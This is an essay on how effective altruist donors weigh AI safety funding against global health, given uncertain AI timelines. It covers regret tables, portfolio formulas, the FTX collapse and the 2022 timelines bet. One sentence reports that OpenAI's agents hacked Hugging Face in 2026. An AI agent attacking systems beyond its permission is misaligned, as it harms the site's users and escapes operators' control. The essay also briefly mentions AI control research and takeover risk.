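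Neither motive has much to do with when AGI will arrive. If everyone in EA expected it in 2045 but still wanted strict rules for AI companies now, officials would have the same reasons to object, so longer timelines would not have spared EA these attacks. It is also unclear whether the attacks have worked, since Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

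If AI takes longer than forecast, later attacks on the movement could be more persuasive. Scribner reports that Trump has called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, and each uneventful year would make that easier to believe. The attacks also link the name "effective altruism" to AI for people who have never heard of its work on malaria, so a failed forecast might now hurt parts of the movement that made no forecasts about AI. There is no sign yet that health donors are leaving for this reason.

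### What FTX cost, and how long recovery took

EA has already lost a great deal of money and trust in a single week. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the movement's most famous donor. He funded the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

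Organisations that had nothing to do with the fraud lost time. The chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to run its parent charity as an emergency measure, and decided in October 2023 not to come back. 80,000 Hours went without a permanent head until January 2024, and it says the prolonged temporary arrangements made it harder to plan ambitiously. It announced in December 2023 that it would separate from the parent charity, and completed the separation in April 2025. It also rewrote its career guide to say more about avoiding harm, using Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale in its advice on earning money to give away.

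The movement as a whole shrank for about two years. *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's report on its 2025 work, describes moderate falls in engagement with its programmes throughout 2023 and 2024. In 2025 engagement grew by 20–25%, against a target of 7.5–10%, and the centre revived several university groups, including Stanford's. A 25% rise makes up for a 20% fall, so if the earlier falls came to less than 20% in total, the programmes were back to about their old size three years after the collapse. Giving recovered too, with Moore's estimate of effective giving two-thirds higher for 2025 than for 2024.

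This is fairly encouraging, but recovering from late AI might go differently. Being wrong about a date is much less shameful than being close to a fraud, especially for organisations that said they were uncertain, and the damage would probably be milder in any one year. But FTX's collapse was obvious and forced people to ask what had gone wrong. If AI is merely late, there may never be a moment that prompts that question. After FTX, EA could also still point to its other work, which 80,000 Hours is now less able to do.

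Bouchard expects EA's funding to survive a crash in AI investment. That seems too confident, because much of the money EA now expects depends on the value of AI companies.

### Degrees, savings and skills

A few students have paused or left their degrees because they expect AI to change everything soon. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, who took a gap year from a mathematics and computer science degree at Columbia in autumn 2022 and went to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It also reports that his officemate there had left Stanford because AI was developing so quickly. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, later left and became a technical writer at the same nonprofit, with no plans to return. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," Blair told *Forbes*, as quoted in Futurism's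 *AGI In the Sky*.

These cases do not all depend on short timelines. Clymer thought there was a high chance that AI would replace most jobs within twenty years, which leaves plenty of time to finish a degree. All three students also found work in a growing field, so they may well not regret leaving even if AI comes late.

Others have saved less. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a Londoner recalls an AI safety researcher saying at a party in 2022 that nobody at the researcher's workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they doubted they would need one. Several people replied that they were still saving, and one said they regretted every payment. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone whose timelines had shortened by about twenty years in a few months compared the change to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, took antidepressants,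 moved into AI work and began giving only to reduce existential risk, but kept saving for retirement while spending more on the present. Another person felt torn about having children.

There seems to be no survey of how many people have left degrees or stopped saving because of short AI timelines. People who post online about these decisions are probably the most affected, so their posts can't be used to estimate how common they are.

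The cost of such a decision is easier to estimate. Suppose someone stops paying $5,000 a year into a pension between the ages of 25 and 35, and the money would have grown by 5% a year after inflation. At 65 they will have about $270,000 less. They could make up the loss by paying in about $4,100 a year on top of the usual $5,000 from 35 to 65. A decision not to have children would be harder to reverse, and for some people it would be permanent.

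*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests multiplying the amount you would normally save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you retire. Someone who puts that chance at 40%, and would otherwise save $1,000 a month, should save $400. This is better than saving nothing, but if AI does not come, that person will retire on only 40% of what they would otherwise have saved. According to the discussions of pensions, the money is also often less locked up than people think, because some American retirement accounts allow early withdrawals, so saving is less wasteful even for someone who expects AI soon.

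Students who seek advice within EA hear arguments for staying in college as well as for leaving. A reply in *How do I plan my life* strongly discourages almost anyone from dropping out without an excellent alternative. It suggests a degree may become more valuable to employers, because AI will let weaker candidates do well on the tests companies now use to tell applicants apart.

Whether a career in AI safety would be wasted depends on what the person learned. Programming, statistics, management and experience of working with governments should be useful in global health or pandemic prevention. Detailed knowledge of how to test a particular kind of AI model may be out of date within a few years, even inside AI safety. People who were already specialists in another field would probably lose most. An epidemiologist who moves to AI policy in 2026 and returns in 2034 will have missed eight years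 of their own field and made two major career changes, which Ord counts among the things that take years to produce benefits.

### Agreeing in advance when to change course

One proposed safeguard is a public tripwire, a measurable event that an organisation promises in advance to act on. A reader of 80,000 Hours' announcement suggested that the organisation promise to leave what the reader called "emergency AGI response mode" and return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a set amount, or if models had not reached a chosen benchmark by 2030. The reader left the numbers for 80,000 Hours to fill in. The promise was meant to reassure people who work on other causes that the turn to AI could be reversed.

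80,000 Hours has said something similar but much looser. It planned to identify signs that its strategy was going wrong and to revisit its priorities after 2025, but said that its threshold for changing the overall approach would be "reasonably high". It gave no figures or dates, and did not commit to any particular response if the signs appeared. So when it moved its expected date for AGI past 2030 and kept its strategy, outsiders could not tell whether the later date was the kind of sign it had meant.

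A good tripwire is hard to design, because the passing of a date may be weak evidence by itself. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2038, which leaves 30% for the years between. If 2031 comes without it, and he has learned nothing else, he should divide that 30% by the 80% of his forecast that is still possible:

30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%

If AI has not arrived by 2031, the chance of it arriving in the following seven years would be higher than the 30% Ord gives those years now. For someone with his views, reaching 2031 without it would be no reason to give up on AI. Someone with shorter timelines would learn more from waiting. On Kokotajlo's forecast, if AI as good as top experts has not arrived by 2029, it will have a 49% chance of arriving during the US presidential term that begins that year. If it has still not arrived by 2033, the chance for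 the following term will be 35%.

The reader's two measures also have problems. Investment reflects what investors expect, and it could collapse while the technology continued to improve. Models might also reach the chosen benchmark score without being close to AGI, which would keep 80,000 Hours in emergency mode indefinitely. A better tripwire would measure whatever the urgency depends on. If the worry is that AI will soon speed up science or replace whole occupations, the tripwire could be how far it has done so by a certain year.

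A promise to change strategy automatically would also be risky, since the measure might fall for an unforeseen reason. 80,000 Hours could instead promise a public review, in which it would either broaden its work again or explain why not. That would take very little effort and make it harder to keep postponing the date without saying so. But a tripwire set for 2031 would not prevent EA's losses before then. 80,000 Hours could quickly decide to cover nuclear security again, but it would then have to find people who still knew the subject.

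## How the two possible mistakes compare

Donors who wait for firmer evidence before funding AI work could make the opposite mistake. Transformative AI could arrive within five years, and the world would then be less prepared than it could have been with their help. Nobody can rule out both mistakes in advance, so donors have to weigh how likely each one is and how bad it would be.

### Two choices and two outcomes

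Imagine a donor with $1 billion who can fund either AI work or proven health programmes. The values in this table are invented.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund AI work | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Fund health | 6 | 10 | 44 |

Work on AI is worth much less if AI takes longer to arrive, because a lot of that work will be out of date by the time anyone needs it. Health work is worth somewhat less if AI arrives soon, because AI might provide better treatments anyway, or cause a catastrophe that kills the people bed nets had saved.

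If timelines are short, a donor who chose health has a regret of 50 − 6 = 44. If they are long, a donor who chose AI has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8. Let p be the probability of short timelines. The two choices have the same expected value when

44p = 8(1 − p), or p = 8 ÷ (8 + 44) ≈ 15%

AI work is the better choice on average if the chance of short timelines is above about 15%. Ord puts that chance at about 20%, which makes AI work worth 11.6 and health 9.2. At 10%, AI work is worth 6.8 and health 9.6. So two people who agree on every value in the table should fund different causes if one puts the chance at 10% and the other at 20%, and the record of AI forecasts is not precise enough to show which is right.

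The table leaves out the possibility that AI arrives in five to fifteen years, which has roughly a 35% chance on Ord's forecast. Including it probably strengthens the case for AI work. If AI work were worth 25 in that case and health 8, AI work would average about 20 using Ord's probabilities, compared with 8.5 for health.

### Which value matters most

This table shows how the break-even probability changes when one value is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

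| Value | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| AI work, short timelines (50) | 30% | 8% |
| AI work, long timelines (2) | 17% | 12% |
| Health, short timelines (6) | 15% | 17% |
| Health, long timelines (10) | 6% | 29% |

Two of the values matter much more than the others: what AI work achieves if AI comes soon, and what health programmes achieve if it does not. Health funders know the second fairly well, since GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life saved could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but probably not ten. The estimate for AI work could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true value were 500, the break-even probability would be under 2%, but if it were 5, health would be the better choice no matter when AI arrived.

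The 50 units are easier to judge when converted into lives. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on health saves 200,000 people. If that represents health's 10 units under long timelines, 50 units represent a million lives. Ord told Wiblin that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. So if timelines are short, $1 billion of AI work would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000 to be worth a million lives.

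That is about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Nobody can measure whether the money will lower the risk by 1 in 8,000 or by 1 in 80,000, and at 1 in 80,000 the value of the AI work falls from 50 to 5. (These figures count only people alive today, and leave out any harm from AI short of extinction.)

AI work could also be worth more than 2 under long timelines, since Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even then. If it were worth 8, the break-even probability would be about 4%.

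### Choosing by regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as an improvement on Abraham Wald's rule, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Wald's rule favours health here, because the worst result is 6 for health and 2 for AI work. Savage thought this sort of reasoning too pessimistic. A donor who follows it gives up a chance of 50 to be sure of at least 6 instead of 2. Minimax regret picks the option that limits how much the donor could miss. That is at most 8 for AI work and 44 for health, so it favours AI work.

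A donor can do better still by splitting the money. If a share s goes to AI, the regret is 44(1 − s) under short timelines and 8s under long ones. Increasing s lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

44(1 − s) = 8s, or s = 44 ÷ 52 ≈ 85%

With 85% in AI, the regret is about 6.8 whichever way things turn out. (This assumes that the last dollar given to each cause does as much good as the first.)

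The 85% share for AI does not depend on how likely short timelines are. Someone who gave short timelines one chance in a thousand would still put 85% into AI, even though health would do almost five times as much good on average.

In 1954 another statistician, Herman Chernoff, criticised the rule for a different reason: adding an option that nobody takes can reverse its verdict. Suppose the donor must choose a single programme, and someone proposes slow research on crops that is worth nothing if AI comes soon and 50 if it takes longer. The best possible result under long timelines is now 50 instead of 10, so the regrets change:

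| | Regret, short timelines | Regret, long timelines | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund AI work | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Fund health | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Fund crop research | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Minimax regret favoured AI work before the crop research was proposed and now favours health, although neither option has changed and the donor does not fund the crop research. If the proposal has revealed how much a donor gives up by choosing AI, that is a reason to fund crops, not health. This sensitivity to new options is especially awkward for effective altruists, because they keep looking for new causes, and each one they find could reverse their ranking of the old ones.

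The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden used regret differently in a 1982 theory meant to explain choices that expected utility theory has trouble with, such as buying both insurance and lottery tickets. In their theory people do take account of probabilities, but they also anticipate how they will feel when they compare what they got with what they could have had. Large gaps count disproportionately. If each gap counted as its square, for example, 44 would become 1,936 and 8 would become 64, and the break-even probability would drop to 64 ÷ 2,000, or about 3%.

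How much people regret a mistake may not match the gaps in the table, though. Someone who gave to AI safety and lives through an uneventful 2040 will have years to regret it and will face criticism. A donor who bought malaria nets won't be alive to regret it if AI kills everyone in 2029. So the fear of regret could push donors towards health even when neglecting AI would lead to the larger loss.

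Ord says a common error in thinking about timelines is to choose a plan that minimises regret instead of one that maximises impact. For example, some people avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI suddenly made years of their work pointless. He told Wiblin that the risk of being overtaken by AI might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. If the project would otherwise have ten times the impact of a quick one, its expected value is still at least five times as high, and feeling like a chump afterwards would not show that starting it was a mistake.

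The same is true of a donor who funds AI safety in 2026 and is still waiting for transformative AI in 2045. But Ord's argument shows only that the donor's embarrassment isn't evidence of a bad decision. The donor may still have chosen badly, by relying on a probability or a value that was unreasonable at the time.

### Whether being unprepared is worse

One can argue for AI work even if short timelines are unlikely, because being unprepared for transformative AI would be much worse, and harder to reverse, than some years of misdirected giving.

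Misdirected giving is also irreversible for the people who die because of it, but donors who see in 2033 that they turned to AI too soon can move their money back and save other people. They might be unable to correct the mistake of turning to AI too late. After an AI catastrophe there might be no donors, and if AI let a small group seize lasting power, later giving might do little to change that.

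The table gives some idea of how much it helps to be able to stop. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion every year. Five years of AI funding under long timelines add up to a regret of 5 × 8 = 40, while five years of health funding before AI arrives add up to 5 × 44 = 220. A donor who put AI first would have to continue the mistake for about 28 years to reach the same regret.

That comparison is reassuring only if donors would stop. For someone with Ord's views, reaching 2031 without transformative AI would be no reason to stop expecting it, so a reasonable donor might carry on, and then do the same in 2036. The asymmetry is therefore weaker for organisations that have not decided what would make them change their plans.

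It also assumes that AI work reduces the danger. If it doesn't, donors should buy bed nets instead, however bad the catastrophe would be. If a quarter of the AI work achieved everything its funders hoped for and the rest achieved nothing, its value under short timelines would fall from 50 to 12.5, and the break-even probability would rise to about 55%. Some of the work could also do harm, for example by provoking badly designed laws or helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. This is more likely when people are in a hurry, because they have less time to check their plans.

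Another worry is that anyone who could describe a big enough disaster could use the same argument to claim the whole health budget. If donors count future generations, they might value AI work at 50,000 instead of 50. The break-even probability would then be about 1 in 6,000, and no realistic evidence about timelines could change the decision.

With a value of 50, the argument largely avoids relying on very small probabilities. A 15% chance is slightly lower than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and people routinely prepare for less likely dangers. But the chance that a single donation makes the difference is still very small. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 8,000, then $5,000 lowers it by 1 in 1.6 billion. Someone who refuses to act on odds like those should reject the argument even if they are certain that AI is coming soon.

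But that would also be a reason not to vote in a national election or help pay for any large project that would go ahead anyway. It seems fairer to judge the whole effort. A reduction in risk of 1 in 8,000 for each billion dollars is small but not absurd. The same test should apply to pandemics and nuclear war, and if work on those lowers the risk by more per dollar, it should get the money first.

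A third reply is that an average does not account for the claims of people who would otherwise have received help. This is the hardest reply to answer with numbers. Some children will almost certainly die for lack of bed nets, though nobody can name them. AI work, however, will most likely save no one, either because the catastrophe would not have happened anyway or because the work would not have prevented it.

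Some moral philosophers, following T. M. Scanlon, compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them together. An unvaccinated child in the Congolese provinces that GiveWell supports has about a 1 in 13 chance of dying young from a preventable disease. A billion dollars of AI work lowers each person's risk by 1 in 8,000 at best. On this view, the child's claim is far stronger than anyone's claim to protection from AI, however many people AI threatens.

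Most effective altruists do add claims together, and refusing to do so has strange results. It could mean treating one very sick patient before preventing a small risk to everyone in a country, even when that risk would kill thousands. The child would also be safer if AI were safer. Still, someone who gives Scanlon's view some weight has a reason to keep funding health even if they put the chance of short timelines well above 15%.

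### The warning of April 2022

Effective altruists have already argued once about whether to act on short timelines immediately. The argument began with an online post, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). After a week of new AI papers, including one on Google's language model PaLM, the author estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous between 2025 and 2029. The post urged the EA community to switch together to advocacy among AI experts, with limits on computing power as a goal.

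Many replies were about what the alarm would achieve rather than the forecast. One reader, who knew people in EA's leadership, pointed out that the post contained no plan and feared that EA would use up its influence for nothing. Another thought the most likely result was hasty policy, such as poorly targeted bans. On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm and described the post as rash, but stood by its probabilities.

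Barnett and Besiroglu had responded the day before, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, because they feared that EA's leaders would do something ill-considered. They listed seven events and offered to bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at odds of 3 to 1 in their own favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on 2030.

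Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, so nobody formally settled the seven terms. By the first deadline they stood roughly as follows:

| Event | Had it happened by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of the MMLU test | Far exceeded on average; unclear for all 57 subjects |
| Over 90% on the MATH test without a calculator | Yes |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Probably |
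| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes |
| A model whose training took 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of computing | Unclear, as companies rarely publish the figures |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | No |
| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | No |

The two clear successes were enough for Barnett and Besiroglu to lose. The Olympiad result came in July 2025, when a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

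The physical tasks took longer. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that the most complete dishwasher demonstration, by the company Figure, was about 40% slower than a person, while the bet allowed less than 20% extra time. The robot handled only larger items. It completed 61 actions in a row without help, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, but the bet required an error rate below 1%, and Figure gave no data on how often the robot fails.

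Tesla was further from its target. Drivers' data showed a critical disengagement, meaning a serious failure of the software, about every 340 miles (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 (Fortune, 2026). The bet also counted mistakes that a human driver corrected in time, so the rate under its terms was probably worse. More recently, Tesla has claimed over 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incident (Compton, 2026). It is unclear what counts as notable, and the bet required results from all the roads and weather in which people normally drive.

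Barnett later said the bet was bad even for someone with medium or long timelines. After downloading the MATH test, he estimated that about 80% of its problems were routine. The previous record of 6.9% had made the test look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, which was already an old and small model. Barnett was surprised that so few people had accepted the offer.

Some of them had good reasons not to bet. One reader noted that someone who gives an event a 30% chance need not bet on it at even odds. Barnett answered that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should have considered them much more likely than 30%. Others asked what use winnings would be after a catastrophe. A reader suggested that the sceptic pay upfront and be repaid with extra if the world still existed on the agreed date.

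Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet but thought it worth making. He and Besiroglu stood to win $1,500 or lose $500, so it was a good bet if their chance of winning was above 25%. Someone who funds AI work because they see a 20% chance of short timelines is reasoning the same way, and should also expect to look wrong most of the time.

Three years later, one reader concluded that the post had been right and its critics wrong, since the people who bet against it had lost. EA, the reader thought, would have been better placed if it had begun warning people in 2022. (The reader also recalled ChatGPT appearing a month after the retraction, but it was nearly eight months.)

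The lost bets support part of this. AI improved at mathematics and programming much faster than the sceptics expected, and the people who took the warning seriously predicted this better. But the post predicted extreme danger, and its period runs until 2029. Barnett did not adopt its view, though his forecasts moved earlier. His median for AI that transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, and his median for AI that does very well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he explained that the later dates allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. Without those, he would have bet weakly on transformative AI before 2039.

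It is harder to say what EA lost by not acting. Even if the forecast was reasonable, the proposed alarm could have been useless, because the post contained no plan anyone could have carried out. More money for safety research might have been a better response. Instead, EA funding for long-term and existential risks seems to have fallen over the next two years, probably because FTX collapsed and Coefficient Giving's assets shrank, not because of the retraction. If AI becomes extremely dangerous before 2029, the field will have lost two of the seven years it had to prepare, mostly for reasons unrelated to anyone's timelines.

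## Whether a hedged portfolio limits the regret

Even donors who care only about expected value, and not about avoiding regret, will usually do better by splitting their money between causes, because the best opportunities in each cause run out. The first $100 million for AI safety probably does more good than the tenth, and the same is true of malaria nets. If every dollar a cause received did as much good as the one before, these donors should give everything to the best cause.

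### How much to give each cause

Suppose each doubling of a cause's budget adds the same amount of good, so that going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $100 million to $200 million did. Economists call these logarithmic returns. Let A be the value of AI work if it pays off, p the chance that it does, G the value of health work, and x the share of the budget that goes to AI. The expected value of the split is

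pA ln x + G ln(1 − x)

An extra dollar for AI does good in proportion to pA ÷ x, and an extra dollar for health does good in proportion to G ÷ (1 − x). If one of these is larger, the donor can gain by moving a dollar to that cause. At the best split they are equal:

pA ÷ x = G ÷ (1 − x), or x = pA ÷ (pA + G)

The table uses A = 4 and G = 1. Its final column assumes that the last dollar does 29% less good when a budget doubles, compared with 50% less under logarithmic returns.

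| Chance that AI work pays off | Best AI share | Best AI share if returns fall more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 29% | 14% |

A donor whose estimate drops from 50% to 10% should cut AI's share by more than half, but should not abandon it. If returns never fell, the donor would give everything to AI above 25% and nothing below it. (The logarithmic formula never leaves a cause with nothing, because it treats the first dollar as infinitely valuable. That is a quirk of the mathematics.)

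Nobody has measured how quickly returns fall as spending on AI safety grows. In health, Coefficient Giving thinks returns fall more slowly for GiveWell's grants than for its own, partly because of GiveWell's larger number of funders and the kinds of projects it supports. This slower decline makes GiveWell's budget more sensitive than most to changes in a funder's views.

Splitting the money also limits regret. In the units of the next table, halving the health budget costs 0.7.

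| AI share | Regret if AI work pays off | Regret if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 67% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Giving 95% to AI is too much even if the work pays off, since the best share would then have been 80%. Donors who make moderate errors lose much less. If the true chance is 25%, a donor who believes it is 50% and gives AI 67% loses the equivalent of 6% of the whole budget, while a donor who gives AI 95% loses the equivalent of 56%. The smaller loss is reassuring because we can't tell from the record of AI forecasts whether 25% or 50% is right, though the record is good enough to make giving AI 95% look reckless on these values.

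The formula applies to all donors' money combined. Suppose an even split is best, and other donors already give $600 million to AI and $1.3 billion to health. Someone with another $100 million should give all of it to AI. A movement can therefore have a hedged portfolio even if almost every donor funds only one cause.

### Work for early and late arrival

Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to when AI might arrive. He told Wiblin that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, while individuals specialise. In his view, people who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution, or to rise to influence over ten years, should not give it up because AI might come first.

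In an essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from planning to having much effect, including at least a year after publication. Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time, so even if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close. He now thinks it is one of the best things he has done.

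The 80% depends heavily on Ord's forecast. For someone whose median forecast is 2030, as Kokotajlo's is for AI as good as top experts, a book begun in 2026 would keep less than half its value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

Another reason to spread work across dates is that conditions would be different if transformative AI arrived late. If it comes in 2028, the US president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, a burst bubble may have wiped out some of those companies, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made strict AI laws popular. Plans that rely on today's officials and technology could all fail together.

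Ord wants most governments, academics and charities to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. They assume that little will change, and AI work is a hedge in case they are wrong. He thinks people who already work on making AI go well have mostly given early arrival this extra weight, and that some may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He is unsure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. For someone who has made that bet, the hedge is slow work that would be useful if AI takes longer.

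People who favour the bet can reasonably argue that preparing for AI to arrive early is more concrete and more neglected. Ord accepts this, and also that neglect can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. Early work may also remain useful if AI is delayed, while a ten-year programme achieves little if AI arrives in three years.

The portfolio formula shows roughly how far this reply goes. If early arrival has a 20% chance, and work aimed at it is three times as valuable as work aimed at later dates, the weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Early work should then get 43% of the effort, about twice its probability. To justify 90%, it would have to be 36 times as valuable as later work, or nine times if the chance of early arrival were 50%. So someone who thinks AI is close, and that a late arrival would be fairly easy to handle, can defend a very lopsided portfolio, but someone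 with Ord's forecast would need a much stronger case.

### How fast to spend

The same formula gives a rough answer to how quickly a fund should spend its money. Treat each year as a separate cause, and suppose that any money left when transformative AI arrives is worth nothing. If there is a 5% chance of arrival every year, spending in the second year counts for 95% as much as spending in the first, spending in the third year for about 90%, and so on. These weights add up to

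1 ÷ 0.05 = 20

so the first year should get one-twentieth of the fund, or 5%. In general, the fund should spend a share each year equal to that year's chance of arrival. With logarithmic returns, this holds whatever interest the fund earns. Ord's 20% over five years works out at about 4.4% a year. Even odds of arrival within four years would mean spending 16% a year.

In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a more detailed model for funders who want AGI to go well. They tentatively concluded that these funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate was at most 3%. Their result supports Coefficient Giving's decision to speed up its AI grants, even for someone who expects AGI much later than Coefficient Giving does.

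Ord had asked a similar question about people's time in a 2014 essay on the timing of labour. He argued that work done long before a danger arrives is more likely to be misdirected, because nobody can yet see which details will matter. But he thought it better to build a research field early, since people who join can train others, and to set its direction before it becomes hard to change. On this view, the right balance between early and late work depends on the kind of work as well as on the forecast.

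### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Within its AI programme, Coefficient Giving has one team for very short timelines, while the others hedge across a range of dates. Its claim that most of this work would be worth doing even under long timelines is weaker than it sounds. An AI grant that does some good in 2045 is better than leaving the money in a bank, but it may do much less good than malaria nets would have done. Coefficient Giving has not published figures that would settle this. The length of its grants gives it some protection. It is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may have bad goals, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It can reconsider both before 2030.

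Coefficient Giving divides its money between causes using what it calls worldview diversification, an idea Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016, when he ran the organisation. A worldview here is a set of beliefs, partly moral, that favours one kind of giving, such as the belief that animals' suffering matters a great deal or that future generations count as much as people alive today. The funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible, not everything behind the most likely one. Karnofsky gave diminishing returns as one reason. He also argued that a funder with experience in several causes can change direction more easily and be useful to donors with different values.

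Coefficient Giving's leaders don't fully agree on how much diversification adds. When the organisation raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, Alexander Berger saw GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable extra form of diversification. His colleague Otis Reid thought that comparing the cost-effectiveness of grants already accounted for the benefit. Both supported the increase, although they also have different AI timelines.

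### Objections to dividing money by worldview

Fixed shares can waste money. Suppose a funder gives half its budget to health and half to AI every year. In 2027, $5,000 either saves one life or buys one unit of AI safety. In 2028 other donors arrive and a life costs $15,000, while a unit of AI safety still costs $5,000. The funder could move $15,000 from AI to health in 2027, then move the same amount back the following year:

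| | Lives saved | Units of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +3 | −3 |
| 2028 | −1 | +3 |
| Total | +2 | 0 |

Two more people live, and the same AI safety work gets done, though some of it happens a year later. The forecaster Nuño Sempere made this kind of objection in 2023 to a simple version of worldview diversification with fixed yearly budgets. It applies less to Coefficient Giving, which changes its budgets a good deal. Coefficient Giving's recent increase in health spending resembles the first half of this exchange, since the funder is buying more health while lives are cheap to save.

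A funder also has to decide what counts as one worldview. A funder that gives a third each to health, animals and catastrophic risks could instead count AI and pandemics separately and give each of the four causes a quarter. Catastrophic risks would then get half the money, even though nobody's views had changed.

A more basic objection is that hedging can mean knowingly doing less good. A funder may expect another dollar to do more good in AI than in health, yet give it to health to be fair to a worldview. Defenders can answer that the estimates are too uncertain to use in this way. The value of campaigns for hens, for example, depends mostly on how much hens matter, which nobody can measure. A funder that followed its best guess would have to move its whole budget whenever someone revised an estimate.

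Some philosophers suggest treating moral views as parties to a negotiation, with more bargaining power for the more plausible ones. This would still give each view something and allow exchanges like the one in the table. The problem of deciding which views to include would remain.

Disagreements about timelines are different, because two people can share all their values and still disagree about when AI will arrive. Time will eventually settle that question, unlike the question of how much a hen matters morally. The formula should therefore treat short timelines as a probability, not as a worldview with its own budget. AI's share of the money need not equal that probability. If AI work is useful only under short timelines, a 20% chance of them implies a 44% share for AI when A = 4 and G = 1.

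### When every cause depends on the same shares

All these calculations assume that the size of the budget does not depend on what happens to AI, which is increasingly untrue for effective altruism.

The new health money that Coefficient Giving expects depends partly on volatile assets. Coefficient Giving does not name these assets, but they very probably include AI shares. In March, it wrote that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of new philanthropy. Berger's estimate to Smith of about $40 billion a year assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both go public. He also said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient Giving itself would become.

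Some of the promised money would fall even faster than the share price. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The company is also setting up a fund of its own, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares, and its board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the value rises by 50%, the fund could own 7% of a company worth half as much again, and its stake would be worth 2.1 times the original amount. If the value halves, so does the stake. The company is worth three times as much in the first case as in the second, but the fund is worth more than four times as much. (The fund may support displaced workers or other causes that effective altruists would not have chosen.)

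AI safety faces the same risk. Redwood Research was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, in July 2026. Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving at the time. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. If the shares collapse, the people who check these companies' systems may lose their funding too.

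Health charities have already been through a smaller version of this, when Coefficient Giving cut its commitment to GiveWell partly because its assets had fallen. It also raised its threshold for health grants, then lowered it in July 2026 to its 2022–23 level. Some programmes therefore met the threshold in 2022, missed it a couple of years later, and met it again in 2026 without having changed.

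In an example with invented numbers, a donor owns $100 million of AI shares and wants to use them to save lives. There is an even chance that AI does well and the shares double, or that it disappoints and they lose 80%. If AI does well, many other donors will be rich and saving one more life will cost $15,000. If AI disappoints, saving one more life will cost $5,000, the same as today.

| Lives saved | AI does well | AI disappoints | Average |
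|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shares and give later | 13,300 | 4,000 | 8,700 |
| Sell now, hold cash and give later | 6,700 | 20,000 | 13,300 |
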